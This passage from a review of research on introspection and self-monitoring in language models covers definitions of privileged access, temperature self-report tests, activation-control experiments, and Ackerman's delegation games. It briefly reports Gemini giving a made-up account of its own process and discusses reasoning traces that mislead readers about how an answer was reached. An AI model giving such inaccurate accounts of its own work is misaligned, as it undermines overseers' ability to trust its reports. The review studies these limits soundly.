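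Existing experiments show signs of all three. Qwen3-8B reacted to the irrelevant statements that Tu and colleagues inserted into traces, and the judge that Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues trained sometimes worked through the problem again. The evidence for internal states comes mostly from short factual questions. Gemma 3, for example, computes the basis for its confidence rating just after its answer. If a reasoning model did the same, removing the trace from a later prompt might barely change its rating, even if the rating used private information.

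### Does self-monitoring require special access?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a fairly broad definition of introspection. A model's report about itself counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. That process can include the model's own words.

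Their main example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then report whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, described the sentence as plain, and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and correctly answered "high". The temperature affected Gemini's answer by changing the sentence it had written.

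Comșa and Shanahan don't accept every plausible report. Gemini's description of how it had written a poem included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that Gemini was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

Judging an answer from its trace can meet their definition, because a failed attempt leaves signs in the text that the model reads and uses to lower its confidence. They also cite a definition by Kammerer and Frankish, which requires that the system represent its own states in a way that it can use to control its behaviour. A model that notes a problem in its trace would meet this requirement only if it acted on the problem, for example by abstaining instead of answering.

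Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes the person and shows them the thermometer. The person can now accurately report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues say introspection requires a process that gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

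The two sides would also disagree about a model that samples several answers to a question and lowers its confidence when they differ. Comșa and Shanahan would count a confidence report made this way as self-monitoring. Song and colleagues presumably would not, because anyone with access to the model can take the same samples with no more computation than the model needs.

To test the temperature example, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real temperature was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

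This shows that the models were responding to style, but it is little evidence about self-knowledge in general. Accuracy was no better than chance even when models judged themselves, so most of these reports would fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition too. A model is also unlikely to have private information about its temperature, because temperature acts on the word probabilities after the network has computed them, and the network can detect it only through the resulting words. A model could more plausibly have private information about how well it remembers a fact, because the memory is in its weights.

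*Looking Inward* (2024) found better evidence of special access. It trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. But the models did poorly when the task required reasoning about long outputs, such as a story. A reasoning trace is also a long output, though predicting one is different from rereading it.

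*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter definition of privileged access. A model has privileged access to information only if an observer who sees all the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover that information, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it. This definition excludes information that anyone can read in a trace.

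They tested whether models could control such states. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a score after each turn, and were told to make the score as high as possible. A probe on the model's activations produced the score by measuring, for example, how positively the model represented the sentence. The text did not indicate what the score measured. The score was higher for positive activations in one condition, higher for negative activations in another, and random in a third.

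In the middle-layer sentiment results, activations became more positive in all three conditions. Some settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. This is evidence against fine control of hidden states, but a model might monitor a state it cannot control. The fixed sentence also prevented the models from writing notes to themselves, and such notes are what could make a trace useful.

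Defenders of the looser definition can reply that the stricter ones would exclude some human self-monitoring. A person who rereads their own long division and finds a mistake is monitoring their own work, even though anyone else could have found it. If Carruthers is right, people learn even their own beliefs by a method that also works on other people.

That reply only partly succeeds. In the theories of Carruthers and of Fleming and Daw, people judge themselves by the same method they use to judge others, but they use evidence that nobody else has, including their inner speech and the information behind their confidence. The theories therefore support the view that self-monitoring can be interpretation, but they don't show that human self-monitoring uses only information available to everyone.

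Another objection is that the trace a model judges may not be its own. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any language model can be given another's conversation history and continue as if it had written it. They partly avoid the problem by having the model write the sentence and the report in a single response. This protection is missing when the model makes a second decision in a separate prompt, where it may treat a swapped trace as its own. For practical purposes, this need not matter, as long as the system that acts next has an accurate record of the work. But a system that judges other models' traces as well as its own has a general skill at checking reasoning, and the "self" in "self-monitoring" refers only to whose reasoning it is checking.

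To decide whether to abstain, a model needs an accurate judgement, and it matters little whether another reader could have reached it. Song and colleagues, however, are interested in introspection because it might let people bypass external evaluators, which requires a model to report something that those evaluators can't find out as easily themselves.

Even to meet the lower standard, a rating has to track the quality of the reasoning as well as guide what happens next. If stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran argues, it guides the decision but tracks the reasoning poorly, so it would not meet that standard.

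However, even a crude signal can be useful if it prompts a more careful check. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, separates monitoring, which assesses the work, from control, which decides how much more effort to spend on it. In one system he describes, fewer than half of the flagged errors were real, but a stronger model then made corrections, and the final accuracy was 88%.

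### Testing self-knowledge without asking for a report

Researchers can't ask an animal to rate its confidence, so they let it skip difficult trials and record when it does. Kumaran and colleagues adapted this method for language models, and they call using confidence to guide decisions "a hallmark of metacognition". The method is also useful for models because they are trained on many descriptions of human doubt and can express doubt convincingly without being uncertain.

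Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned the opt-out test into a Delegate Game. A model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. Suppose the model can answer 50 of 100 questions and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The team gets about 60 right if the model passes every question, but about 80 if it keeps exactly the 50 it can answer and passes the rest.

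Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed on the ones it had got wrong. He also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's subject and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Even after these controls, many of the 17 models were more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Using the model's original uncertainty over the answer options instead of its correctness raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

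Models often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them.

A model can also score badly because it delegates too often or too rarely, even if it has useful information about which questions it can answer correctly. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was similar when the models had no teammate and could pass instead.

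Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, asks whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because any change of prompt can alter an answer, he also ran a version in which the original answer had supposedly been lost. The score is:

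(share changed when told "wrong" − share changed when told "lost") / (1 − share changed when told "lost")

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second scores 0.5, which is about what the best models scored. Some might have raised their scores by choosing at random, picking implausible options, or becoming less consistent. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These models were not the strongest in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging one's chance of being right may be separate skills.

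The games provide evidence that models can act on some internal sign of uncertainty without putting it into words. They don't show that only the model itself has access to that sign. Controlling for visible features of a question is a weaker test of this than having another model predict the same decisions, and Moran and Whiting found that 20 models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard.

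Neither game gives the model a trace to reread. The Delegate Game's uncertainty measure also works poorly for models that reason before answering, because their token probabilities vary too little to compare with their choices. A version of the Delegate Game for traces would show the model its finished answer and reasoning, then let it keep the answer or delegate the question. Kumaran's commit-or-abstain experiment is similar. Including traces the model didn't write would show whether its choice depends on who wrote the reasoning.

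### What the trace leaves out

A trace records the words a model chose, not the computation behind them. Suppose a model gives 55% probability to one date and 45% to another, then writes the first. The trace shows only the date it wrote, not how close the choice was. Even if the model recomputes those probabilities when it rereads the conversation, it may not be able to use them to rate its confidence.

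The problem is greater when whole steps are missing. A model might multiply 17 by 24 without writing down the steps and get the wrong product. A reader can catch the mistake by doing the multiplication, but can't find the step that went wrong because it isn't in the text. The more a model can solve without writing down its steps, the less any reader can learn from its trace.

Written steps can also mislead because they can appear to have produced the answer when they didn't. If a model settles on an early guess and then writes text in its favour, as Hiremath and Hiremath propose, the later checks will look like independent support. A reader who trusts those checks will be too confident in the answer, and so will the model if it judges its answer by reading its own trace.

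Missing steps also make the experiments with altered traces harder to interpret. If a model did most of its work without writing it down, removing or editing the trace may hardly change its confidence. That could look like evidence that the model solves the problem again or draws on private states, when the actual reason is that the trace recorded little of the work.
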